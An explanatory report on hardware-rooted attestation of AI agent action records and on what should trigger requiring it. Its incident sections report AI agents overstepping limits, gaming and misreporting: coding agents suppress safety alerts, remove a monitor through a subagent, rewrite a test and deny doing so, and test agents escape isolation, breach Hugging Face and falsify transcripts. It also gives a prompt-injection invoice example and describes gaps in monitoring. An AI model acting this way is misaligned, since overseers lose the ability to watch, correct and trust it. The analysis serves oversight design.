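# Hardware-rooted attestation of AI actions: when to require it and how much

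## How an AI system's action is recorded and tied to hardware

Hardware-rooted attestation is a way of proving to someone at a distance what software a computer is running. A chip in the computer keeps a tally of the software that the machine loads. On request, it signs a statement about that tally with a key that the machine's owner cannot copy or change. System administrators have used the technique for years to check that laptops and cloud servers started up with unmodified software. In 2026 several groups of engineers proposed a new use for it: attaching the chip's signed statement to the records that AI agents leave of what they do. (An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions such as sending emails, editing files or moving money.)

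If such records become practical, a legislature, a regulator or a customer drafting a contract could require them for every high-stakes use of AI. Or they could require stronger proof as the risk rises, and make allowances for privacy, local law and operators (the organisations or people that run the AI systems) who cannot get the hardware. Whoever sets the rule has to decide which actions the operator must record and how strong the proof behind each record must be, and can be strict about one and relaxed about the other.

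### One payment, three kinds of record

Suppose a finance manager allows an AI agent to pay one named supplier, up to a fixed amount, before the end of the month. The agent sends the bank an instruction for £40,000, and the bank pays it. Eight months later, an auditor asks who approved the payment, whether the supplier and the amount were within the limits, and whether the money arrived. The company has told its regulator that payments go through a particular model version, which outside testers examined, with a filter that blocks suspicious payees. The auditor also asks whether that model version and filter were running on the day of the payment.

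This example, with some details added, comes from *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), which uses it to show what a record has to contain. Anton Sokolov is a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn. How much the auditor can establish depends on which kind of record the company kept.

Most software already keeps a log of timestamped descriptions in a file or database. This is fine for finding bugs, but an auditor can rely on it as evidence only as far as they trust everyone with an administrator's password, because any of them can change, delete or add entries without leaving a trace.

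A signed, hash-chained log is harder to tamper with. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Even the slightest change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. In a chained log, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the software signs each entry with a private key. Anyone who alters the payment entry breaks the match with the next entry, and has to rebuild and re-sign everything after it to hide the change. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source tool of this type for AI agents, in which the vendor runs the log but cannot edit it, and the customer can verify it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, uses the name "action evidence package" for a signed record that holds an identifier for the action, the person or policy that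 authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome.

Sokolov concedes that chaining alone doesn't stop the operator from cutting off the most recent entries or showing different versions of the chain to different readers. Regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside party prevents much of this. The signature is a more serious problem because the signing key sits inside the software being audited. A valid signature shows that the entry came from whatever software held the key, but not what that software was. If the company had quietly swapped the approved model for a cheaper one in April, its log would have kept filling with well-formed, correctly signed entries.

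A hardware-backed record binds the same signed entry to a fresh statement from a chip about the machine's state. Sokolov compares the plain action record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and the chip's statement to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and independent investigators open. The comparison is a little generous to the chip, because a flight recorder measures the aircraft's speed and altitude itself, whereas the chip does not observe the payment. It attests to the machine on which the record was written. In the later draft, Sokolov more carefully says that the operator's software still reports the action and its outcome, and that the binding ties this report to a machine whose state somebody else has checked.

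### From start-up to verdict

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9334, an architecture for this kind of checking called Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS). It divides the work among several roles. The *attester* is the machine being checked, and it produces evidence about its own state. The *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. An *endorser*, typically the chip's maker, vouches to the verifier for the chip and its keys. A *reference value provider*, typically the software's publisher, tells the verifier what the correct measurements are.

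In the payment case, the attester is the company's server, the verifier might be an independent checking service, and the relying party is the bank at the moment of payment or the auditor eight months later. Sokolov points out that these roles are functions, and one organisation can perform several of them. But a company that does its own verifying is vouching for itself, which the architecture is designed to avoid.

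The process begins when the server powers on. Each piece of start-up code computes a hash of the next piece before handing control to it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, and the boot loader hashes the core of the operating system. The operator can extend this chain to the agent software and the model file. Each hash is called a *measurement*.

On many machines the measurements go into a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component with a small set of platform configuration registers. No program can write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the TPM computes

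new value = hash(old value, measurement)

and stores the result. The final value thus depends on every component that the machine loaded and on the order in which it loaded them. Say the register starts at zero and the machine loads components A and B. The register ends at hash(hash(0, A), B). Had the machine loaded a doctored version of A, the register would hold something else from that point on, and an attacker who wanted to steer it back to the expected value would need to find a measurement that makes the hash come out right. With a sound hash function nobody can do that. The only other way back is to restart the machine, which starts the measuring again as well.

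Code outside the TPM takes the measurements and sends it the results, so Sokolov counts that code as part of the attester's trusted core. If someone corrupts that code, the TPM will sign whatever it receives.

The TPM holds an attestation key whose private half never leaves the chip. When a program asks for a *quote*, the TPM uses this key to sign a digest of the selected registers and a short field of data that the caller supplies, called the qualifying data. The quote is therefore a compact, checkable statement that a chip with this key had these register values.

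The verifier also needs to know when the quote was made, because a company could save a quote from January, when the approved model was running, and present it in June. To prevent this, the verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, called a *nonce*, with its request. The TPM signs the nonce as part of the quote's qualifying data, so it must have produced the quote after the verifier chose the number. RFC 9334 also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which are markers that many machines share for a set period. These suit an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour and cannot wait for a verifier's challenge before each one.

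The verifier then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is correct, and that the register values match the reference values for the software the company says it runs. It produces an *attestation result*. Project Veraison, which began at the chip designer Arm and now belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium, is an open-source verifier.

The relying party still has to make its own checks after a favourable attestation result, because an uncompromised machine can send a payment that nobody authorised. In Sokolov's example, it checks that the manager's mandate is valid and covers this supplier and amount, that the hashes of the instruction and the outcome match what it saw itself, that nobody has used the action's identifier before, and that the attestation result still applies. An old record can stay cryptographically valid for years, but it does not entitle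 anyone to a second payment.

### TPMs, secure enclaves and GPUs

A TPM records how a machine started up, but it does not isolate anything running on that machine. An administrator of the server can still log in, read the agent's memory and perhaps interfere with the agent while it runs. The TPM's registers will not reflect that interference unless something measures it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses that problem. It is a part of the processor that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine, from everything else on the computer and can attest to what it runs. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization, encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators and control software cannot read it (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Intel's equivalent is TDX. In a TEE, the processor platform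 measures the protected software as it loads and signs a report on it, so the verifier no longer has to check every other program on the server. The report can also include data from the caller. In Intel's older SGX system, this field is called "report_data", and it does the same job as a TPM's qualifying data.

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and an ordinary GPU lies outside the main processor's protected memory. A confidential-computing GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100, extends the protection by encrypting the data it exchanges with the TEE on the main processor. It also has its own signing key, which it uses to attest to its identity, firmware and security settings. The GPU's report does not identify the model, so software inside the TEE normally has to hash the model file. A verifier checking an AI system will therefore usually need evidence from both the main processor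 and the GPU.

None of these devices identifies a model by itself, so an auditor can learn which model version ran only if someone built the system to measure the model file. Sokolov notes that not every deployment does this today.

### Binding the outcome to the quote

So far the chip's statement covers the machine, and the action record covers the payment. To connect them, the record cites the quote, and the agent's software hashes the outcome and puts that hash, along with the nonce, into the quote's qualifying data, so that the chip's signature covers both. This is *output binding*. Citing the quote would be too weak on its own, because the company could later rewrite the outcome, re-sign the record with its own key and cite the same quote again. Engineers have bound application data in this way for years, as Sokolov acknowledges. The new part is applying it to the record of an AI agent's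 action and giving the reader a combined verdict.

Sokolov tested the approach in four cases on a single workstation. A simulated start-up filled registers 0 to 3 of a TPM, with register 3 holding a stand-in for the model's measurement. The outcome came from a made-up action record. The TPM then signed a quote that carried the hash of that outcome and a fresh nonce, and a small program standing in for a full verifier checked the signature, the qualifying data and the register values.

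With the machine in its approved state and the right nonce, everything matched and the verdict was *Attested*.

In the swapped-model case, Sokolov extended a different value into register 3. A signed log alone would not have revealed the swap, because the TPM had signed what was in its registers and the signature was still valid. But the values no longer matched the reference, so the verdict was *Contested*.

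In the replay case, Sokolov answered a new nonce with the quote from the first run. That quote contained the old nonce, so the check failed and the verdict was *Expired*.

The last case paired the valid first quote with a forged outcome. The forged outcome's hash did not match the one the TPM had signed, so the program rejected the pair before reaching any verdict on the platform.

Sokolov proposes those three platform verdicts, along with three verdicts on authority, for readers who do not want to look at register values. An action is *Authorised*, *Unauthorised* or *Indeterminate*, depending only on the action record and the policy in force, not on hardware evidence. A full verdict combines one from each set, so nine pairs are possible. The experiment kept the authority verdict fixed at Authorised and so covered three of them. Sokolov is most interested in the pair Authorised and Contested,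 in which the payment was properly authorised but the machine was not the one the company described. The platform verdicts include no term for a machine that supplies no evidence, and any rule that covers operators without suitable chips would need one.

The experiment used swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM chip. An emulator keeps its keys in ordinary software under the operator's control, which a hardware root of trust is supposed to prevent. The measurement also did not include a real model file. Sokolov states both limits plainly and calls the result a feasibility demonstration. It shows that the protocol can distinguish the four cases, but not how well the scheme would hold up on real chips against a determined operator, or what it would cost to run.

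In a second run, reported in the draft of 31 August 2026, Sokolov replaced the stand-in checker with a local copy of Veraison but still used an emulated TPM. This time the outcome's hash went into register 4, and the qualifying data held only the nonce. Veraison returned "affirming" for the good state, and "contraindicated" both when the register held a different outcome and when Sokolov flipped one byte of the signed statement. (The terms come from a draft IETF vocabulary for attestation results.) Every new outcome changes the register, so the verifier cannot keep one correct value on file. For the test, Sokolov gave Veraison the correct register value for that one record in advance. In real use, the verifier would start from the approved value and compute what the register should hold after the record being checked.

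More tellingly, Veraison's reference scheme for TPMs checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce in the quote with the nonce for the session, so a stale quote could have come back as "affirming". Sokolov stresses that this is a community-maintained reference scheme and not a production service, and the fix is simply to extract the nonce from the quote and reject any mismatch. Still, an operator could have bought the right chips, produced genuine quotes and received favourable results without any assurance that the evidence was current, and a rule that merely required "attestation" would not have prevented this.

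### Draft standards for the record

A bank in one country can check a record from an agent in another only if both use a common format. Several formats are under development, but none is a finished standard.

Sokolov's draft proposes these fields for recording a single action: an identifier; hashes of the authority, instruction, outcome and platform evidence; and an optional hash of the previous record. The draft is an individual submission, which anyone may make to the IETF, and in it Sokolov asks the relevant working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. The draft expires on 4 March 2027 unless Sokolov renews it.

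*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a broader signed format that covers an agent's entire session, including messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. Birkholz and colleagues reviewed eleven laws, standards and sets of guidance, from the EU's AI Act to the payment card industry's security rules, and identified eleven categories of requirement that most of them share, including automatic logging, precise timestamps, naming whoever acted, and keeping logs for a minimum period. These requirements concern what an operator must record and keep, and can apply whether or not the record is tied to hardware. The format is designed to also serve as evidence in the RATS sense, which would let an operator add the hardware later. Another IETF draft joins the format to vCon, an existing format for conversations that involve people.

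### TRACE

The proposal with the most industry support is TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. It builds on existing standards, and the whole record fits in one Entity Attestation Token, the envelope that the IETF standardised in 2025 for claims of this sort. The sample record in the documentation of *TRACE* v0.1 is for a payments agent, as it happens, and has these fields:

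| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| eat_profile | The version of the TRACE format |
| iat | The time of issue |
| subject | The identity of the agent |
| model | The model's provider, name and version, and a hash of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) |
| runtime | The type of TEE, its measurement, and an address for material to check the measurement against |
| policy | A hash of the rules that applied to the agent, their version, and whether the system enforced them |
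| data_class | The sensitivity of the data, here "confidential" |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the agent's tool calls and the number of calls |
| build_provenance | Which build system produced the software, with a hash and a rating of how far to trust the build |
| appraisal | The verifier's verdict, its address and the policy it applied |
| transparency | A link to an entry in a public, append-only register |
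| cnf | A public key tied to the record |

The auditor from the payment example could use the model and runtime fields to identify what ran. The policy field covers the payee filter, provided that the filter is among the hashed rules. The payment would be one of the tool calls, but the record holds only a hash of those, so the auditor would have to get the transcript from the company and check that its hash matches. The sample has no separate field for the manager's mandate or the outcome. Sokolov's draft includes both but has no fields for the model or the policy, so an operator who wanted to satisfy this auditor completely might use both formats.

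The sample's model field contains the name of an Anthropic model and a hash of its weights, and the sample also lists a runtime on an AMD processor. A company that uses such a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it cannot hash them. It could only copy the hash from the provider or rely on the provider to attest to the provider's machines.

Version 0.1 supports Intel's and AMD's TEEs, NVIDIA's H100 and, on request, a platform from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. Support for confidential GPUs in general is planned for v0.2. A working implementation applies policy at the point where an agent calls a tool, which is where a rule about payees would have to operate. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, cautions that the record does not show that the model's decisions are correct, safe or lawful.

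Accounts of who developed TRACE differ slightly. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, describes it as a contribution from OPAQUE and as the joint work of AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi. Poireault credits OPAQUE with the development and the other four with support. TII (2026) counts itself, AMD, Intel and OPAQUE as founding collaborators and Microsoft as a supporter. In every account, the developers include companies that sell the chips and services that others would have to buy if TRACE were required. NVIDIA is not named in any of them, although the format supports its hardware.

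That commercial interest is one reason the governance matters. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would provide vendor-neutral governance for TRACE and that the technical work would take place in the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The developers had originally planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation.

The developers launched *TRACE* in June 2026 as a "Developer Preview" and warned of breaking changes before version 1.0. The sample record contains a date mismatch that suggests some haste. Its time of issue decodes to 23 June 2025, but its link to the public register is dated 23 June 2026. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software package in its first ten weeks. Such counts include repeated downloads by automated systems, so they give little idea of how many organisations use TRACE for real payments or for anything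 else.

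## What a hardware-backed record proves and what it does not

Suppose that the company in the payment example did everything properly. It measured the model file and the payee filter, a real TPM signed a fresh quote that covered the outcome, and an independent verifier returned a favourable result. Eight months later the auditor checks the record and every hash matches. It would be natural to conclude that the payment was fine, but that conclusion runs together five separate claims:

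1. The platform was genuine, meaning that a real chip from a known maker signed the statement.
2. The machine had loaded the approved software and the approved model.
3. Software on that machine recorded this outcome.
4. Somebody with the power to approve the payment had approved it.
5. Making the payment was right.

The chip's signature is direct evidence that the platform was genuine. If the measurements cover the right files, the signature also supports the claim about what the machine loaded. Binding the recorded outcome to the attestation quote ties it to that machine. The signature doesn't show whether the action was approved or right. Sokolov writes that a perfect appraisal of the platform "says nothing about whether an action was authorised".

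A TPM signs the hash of a fraudulent payment just as it signs the hash of an honest one. If the manager's mandate expired on 31 March and the agent paid on 1 April, the platform evidence would look the same as it did the day before, because the machine is still genuine and the model is still the approved one. An auditor can catch this by reading the mandate. But whether the payment was right may depend on facts that no computer recorded, such as whether the supplier delivered the goods. If it didn't, the company has lost £40,000 even though the payment was properly approved and the evidence is flawless.

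The claim about recording also depends on the software. The chip signs whatever outcome the software reports, so the auditor can infer that the money arrived only if the measured program is known to report outcomes accurately. This claim is therefore no stronger than the claim about what the machine loaded. A matching hash shows only that the loaded file is the same as the reference file, so if the outside testers missed a flaw in the model, the record proves that the company ran the flawed model.

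### Gaps in the evidence

In a **prompt injection** attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. A fraudster might send the payment agent an invoice with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent's code, weights and filter are in their approved state when it pays the new account. If the mandate names the supplier but not the account number, the check on authority could pass too.

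*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) puts prompt injection and the poisoning of training data outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. The framework is a public draft from two security companies and MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government. A record would still help investigators after a prompt injection. If it includes a hash of the agent's inputs and the company kept the invoice, they can show which document the agent read, and the company can't quietly substitute a cleaner one.

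**Actions outside the recorder.** A record proves that an action on it happened, or at least that the software reported it, but not that nothing else happened. An agent that has a web browser or a command line as well as the recorded payment tool may have a second way to move money. It may also write a program that acts later, or start another agent on a machine without a recorder. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw a version of this problem in several cases, when an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off. The monitor still covered the original agent but not what it had launched.

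The bank can close this gap for payments by refusing any instruction without a valid record, so that the agent can't make payments by bypassing the recorder. This works only where the recipient checks, and a stranger's server that the agent breaks into will not check for an attestation result.

**Changes after start-up.** Spina and colleagues write that most attestation today checks a machine at a single moment, usually when it starts, and so misses unauthorised code that the machine loads later. A fresh nonce doesn't fix this, because it shows only that the chip signed recently, and the measurements it signed may be three weeks old.

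Measuring files as they load is particularly unreliable for AI software, because much of it consists of Python scripts that fetch or generate more code as they run, and the measurements may miss that code. Spina and colleagues propose checking the machine continuously while it works, but acknowledge that this also has limits. Behavioural monitoring compares a program's activity with an expected pattern, so an attacker who stays within the pattern will not trigger it. It also doesn't inspect the content of permitted messages, so it may not distinguish a payment to the wrong account from any other payment.

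**Unmeasured model files.** A file of model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing all of it at start-up would cause an unacceptable delay, according to Spina and colleagues. They propose storing the weights under authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the file. The machine has to decrypt the weights anyway to use them, so the check adds little processing. The software should then record the resulting digest as evidence. Spina and colleagues regard this as equivalent to hashing the file at start-up.

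Successful decryption is equivalent for detecting tampering, but it shows only that the file is the one somebody encrypted. The auditor wants to know whether outside testers examined that same file. Somebody has to link the encrypted file to the tested one, for example with the model publisher's signature over the weights and configuration, which the framework also calls for.

Besides the weights, an agent's behaviour depends on the operator's standing instructions to the model and on the filter's rules. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping such rules in separate files so that software can measure them individually. Many agents also consult outside documents and databases. The framework lets an operator register approved sources and flag connections to any others, but an approved source can still contain a false bank account number.

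Running the approved model on the recorded input and comparing the answers is usually not a workable way to check a suspicious record, because the same input can lead to a different output each time. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then normally picks one at random.

Sokolov explains that to repeat a run exactly, the record would have to cover the settings that control this choice and the random number generator's internal state when generation began. A seed (the number that starts the generator) is enough only if the software resets the generator each time and uses a fixed algorithm. Even then, the repeat may differ because computers round their arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) equals 0. Graphics processors split long sums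 among many circuits and may add the parts in a different order on different runs. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and with it all the text that follows.

This leaves the link between the recorded outcome and the attested machine intact, but the auditor cannot independently confirm that link by repeating the work. Cryptographers have been developing a different kind of evidence, zero-knowledge proofs of model execution, which prove, without revealing all of the inputs, that someone carried out a particular computation. Sokolov considers the two approaches compatible and notes that they fail in different ways.

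### Who the auditor still has to trust

Hardware evidence lets the auditor rely on the chip maker and the verifier instead of the operator's word about its own software. Sokolov says this moves the trust question rather than dissolving it, and calls the underlying assumptions about supply chains and key management "real and non-trivial".

How many organisations this involves depends on how the evidence arrives. Spina and colleagues distinguish three paths. In a silicon-rooted path, the relying party checks the chip's certificates against the chip maker's published root certificate, with no running service in between. In a provider-mediated path, the cloud company checks some of the evidence and returns a signed token to confirm that it was valid. In a vendor-service-mediated path, the chip maker runs the checking service. A single AI system can mix these paths, using a silicon-rooted path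 for the main processor and the chip maker's service for the GPU.

The framework does not rank these paths and only calls for operators to disclose which ones they use. That seems too neutral for auditing AI actions, because a provider-mediated path requires the auditor to trust the cloud company, which the TEE was meant to avoid. This may be acceptable to an auditor with no reason to suspect the company, but if the company also operates the AI system, the operator is again vouching for itself.

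The platform running a large model may consist of a main processor and eight GPUs. The framework requires a separate report from every GPU and treats one failure as a failure of the whole machine. It also derives each GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the main processor's, so that an operator can't combine a report from its own processor with a passing report from a GPU in another machine.

A valid report for a genuine TEE also does not prove that the bank is connected to that TEE. Companies commonly put a load balancer or security gateway in front of their servers, and many of these end the outside encrypted connection and open a new one to the server. The bank then has a secure connection to the gateway and a valid attestation of a TEE behind it. Spina and colleagues say this problem affects most real-world deployments. An operator can avoid it by using a load balancer that passes the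 encrypted connection through without decrypting it, or by setting up a second encrypted channel inside the first.

### Risks outside the MITRE framework

Spina and colleagues also list five categories of risk that their framework leaves out or cannot fully remove, two of which concern the protected software. Attestation doesn't remove bugs from an agent's code, although runtime checks may catch the consequences when someone exploits one. It also doesn't detect attacks that change only data or misuse a program's logic, such as setting a flag that marks an ordinary user as an administrator. Altering a supplier's account number in the company's database is an attack of this kind, since it leaves every program involved exactly as its publisher released it.

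The other three concern the machine. Whoever controls the host can shut down the protected software or drop its network traffic, so even an honest agent may fail to produce records. Chips shared by several customers may leak information through side channels, indirect traces of a computation such as its timing. New side channels can appear before the chip maker has a fix. Finally, the framework relies on the cloud provider's physical security to protect the chip from physical attacks.

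That last exclusion matters to anyone who wants proof against a dishonest operator. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines showed that they could defeat the attestation of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their products' protections. An operator that keeps the machines in its own building already has this access, while one that rents machines in somebody else's data centre would need to get past that company's guards and staff. The same favourable attestation result is therefore weaker evidence when the operator houses the machines itself, and a reader can't tell whether that is the case unless the record states where the machine was and who could reach it.

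### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened its monitoring for AI misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October. Neither agent was under attack or working on anything unusual.

In the first case, a researcher had asked an agent to search through employee feedback on Slack without posting anything. When the monitor stalled, the agent initially reasoned that this instruction didn't cover safety alerts, but then ordered them suppressed. A subagent, to which it had delegated part of the work, emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, Zorz reports, but no human got an alert.

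A hardware-backed record might have flagged this, depending on what OpenAI measured. If the measurements covered only the model and the monitoring program, the verdict would have been *Attested*, since both were presumably unmodified. If they also covered the alert settings, and the machine produced a new quote after the change, the empty lists would have caused a mismatch. Somebody would still have had to read that verdict. In this case the findings were already on file, but nobody saw them because notification failed.

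The second agent had to migrate a program to match reference code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it passed the work to a subagent with a looser instruction, to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then treated this as permission to remove the monitor. The migration also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked directly, the agent said it hadn't removed the monitor.

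Attestation could also have failed here in a less obvious way. The agent's job was to change the software, so a new hash was expected. If the company's build system automatically publishes the hash of each new version as the reference value, the program without a monitor will match its reference value and pass the check. The check is useful only if someone the agent cannot influence controls the reference values. Spina and colleagues similarly require the platform's supplier to set the reference values for the operating system and its monitoring software, and they do not let a customer override them.

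A hardware-backed record of the agent's file changes would have exposed the false denial, but a signed log that the agent couldn't edit would have done the same without special hardware. The record might also have supported a verdict of *Unauthorised* if it included the original instruction to keep the monitor and not only the looser version. It would not have explained the behaviour. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

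### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far more serious. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and mostly in isolation from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

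OPAQUE, the company behind much of TRACE, presented the incident as an argument for its approach. Poireault reports that the company said written policies and the configuration of a sandbox (an isolated computer for running untrusted programs) don't by themselves prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if TRACE were generally adopted, it would be possible to control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did".

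An outsider could have used attested records to verify which safeguards were running during the test, and a regulator might well want to do that rather than take OpenAI's word. OpenAI already knew which ones were running. It had chosen to run these evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running. A check on the software would have passed, because the models were the ones OpenAI meant to test.

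A hardware-backed record cannot fully support Fulkerson's promise to prove what agents did. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. If an agent falsifies an entry before it reaches the recorder, the chip will sign the false entry, and any later change to it will be detectable. METR also notes that its data missed a small fraction of the activity connected with the attack. Signing each transcript would not have recovered that activity.

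Days after the attack on Hugging Face began, the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Start-up measurements would not have helped there, but repeated checks of the running machines might have. At Hugging Face, servers that had started in a good state later ran the intruders' commands.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A complete, searchable record of outgoing commands might have shortened that delay and helped reconstruct what happened. Preventing the intrusion depended more on someone reacting to the warning signs. One of OpenAI's internal teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted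 the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

In the Binance case, the AI system apparently followed its user's instructions, but that user was an attacker. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the cryptocurrency exchange's own account. In September 2026 the attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded an engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of those wallets.

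If the AI tool was unmodified, a hardware-backed record of its actions on 20 October would have shown a genuine machine running approved software. The requests came from a real employee's computer, so they may also have appeared to carry that employee's authority. This step in a $6.3 billion theft could then have received a combined verdict of *Authorised* and *Attested*, the best of Sokolov's nine. A narrower mandate that excluded colleagues' systems from this engineer's use of the tool might have produced a different verdict. The record would also have given investigators a reliable list of what the attackers asked the tool to do.

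A rule about AI actions would not have required a record of the theft itself, because the script that drained the wallets used stolen credentials and, according to Binance, not the AI tool. A broader rule might have required the signing service to accept requests only from machines that provided attestation. The attackers could not then have used stolen credentials alone from their own computers. But they also controlled two wallet developers' systems, and a request from one of those might have passed.

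## What should trigger the requirement: the use, the action, the system's capability or distrust of the operator

A rule about AI actions would have covered the hijacked tool at Binance but not the script that emptied the wallets. A phrase like "high-stakes AI" doesn't specify what a rule covers. Lawmakers could base the requirement on a system's purpose, what it does at a given moment, how capable the model is, or how far others can trust the company that runs it. Each of these is a possible *trigger*, the condition that brings a system or an action under the requirement.

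Five awkward cases show how differently the triggers behave:

- A bank's credit-scoring model rates loan applicants, and a loan officer makes every decision.
- An agent makes 5,000 payments a day of about £40 each.
- A small, simple model opens and closes a valve in a water network.
- One of the most capable models on the market drafts emails, which an employee reads and sends.
- Several agents work in a chain, and only the last one does anything outside the company's own computers.

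A good trigger would pick out the cases where somebody may suffer real harm and later need to find out what the system did. On that view the bank, the payer, the water company and everyone in the chain should keep records. The email drafter needn't, because a person reads each draft before it goes anywhere. None of the four triggers produces that result:

| Case | Use | Action | Capability | Distrust |
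|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught if the bank could gain by switching models |
| Thousands of small payments | Missed | Missed unless someone adds them up | Depends on the model | Caught if the money belongs to others |
| Valve | Caught at some utilities | Caught | Missed | Usually missed |
| Email drafter | Caught or missed, depending on its marketing | Missed, rightly | Caught | Usually missed, rightly |
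| Chain of agents | Caught as a whole, if its purpose is on the list | Only the last agent caught | Only the strongest models caught | Caught where the chain crosses between companies |

### Use: the EU's list

The EU's AI Act defines high-risk AI mainly by use. Under *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be, or to be a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that needs a third-party assessment under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),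 a research note last updated in October 2026.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems will have to be able to log events automatically, but the text doesn't mention hardware. A legislator who wanted hardware-backed records could use the same high-risk classification and add that requirement.

Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, so the credit-scoring model is covered, even with a loan officer involved. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification only on the system's intended purpose, which a human in the loop doesn't change.

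The bank's supplier might still try the exemption in Article 6(3). It lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
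- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A credit score fits none of these. The Commission regards a specific evaluation of a case as decisive, not preparatory, and doubts that assigning scores can ever be a narrow procedural task. In any case, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their finances or reliability. This seems right, since a busy loan officer will probably overrule few scores.

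To claim the exemption, the provider assesses its own system, documents the reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. But whether the exemption is justified depends on what the system does in practice, and a hardware-backed record would be good evidence of that. If the requirement doesn't cover exempt systems at all, that evidence will be missing for the systems whose status is most open to argument. An ordinary log for exempt systems would fill some of the gap.

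Annex III doesn't cover the payments agent, because the list is exhaustive and paying suppliers isn't on it. Even the £40,000 payment that the auditor was investigating would fall outside, since the amount of money doesn't affect whether a system is covered. The Commission counts a system that assesses individuals for a higher credit-card limit as high-risk, but not one that decides only on margin loans, which investors take out against their shares and which can be far larger. The list is meant to protect people's access to things they need, not to cover every use where a mistake is expensive.

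Whether the valve controller is high-risk depends on details that have little to do with danger. Annex III covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission reads this as applying only where a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same controller on the same kind of valve would be high-risk at a designated utility but not at a smaller one without the designation. The utility doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation, so a vendor may not know whether the rules apply. The Commission says the customer can write the high-risk requirements into the contract.

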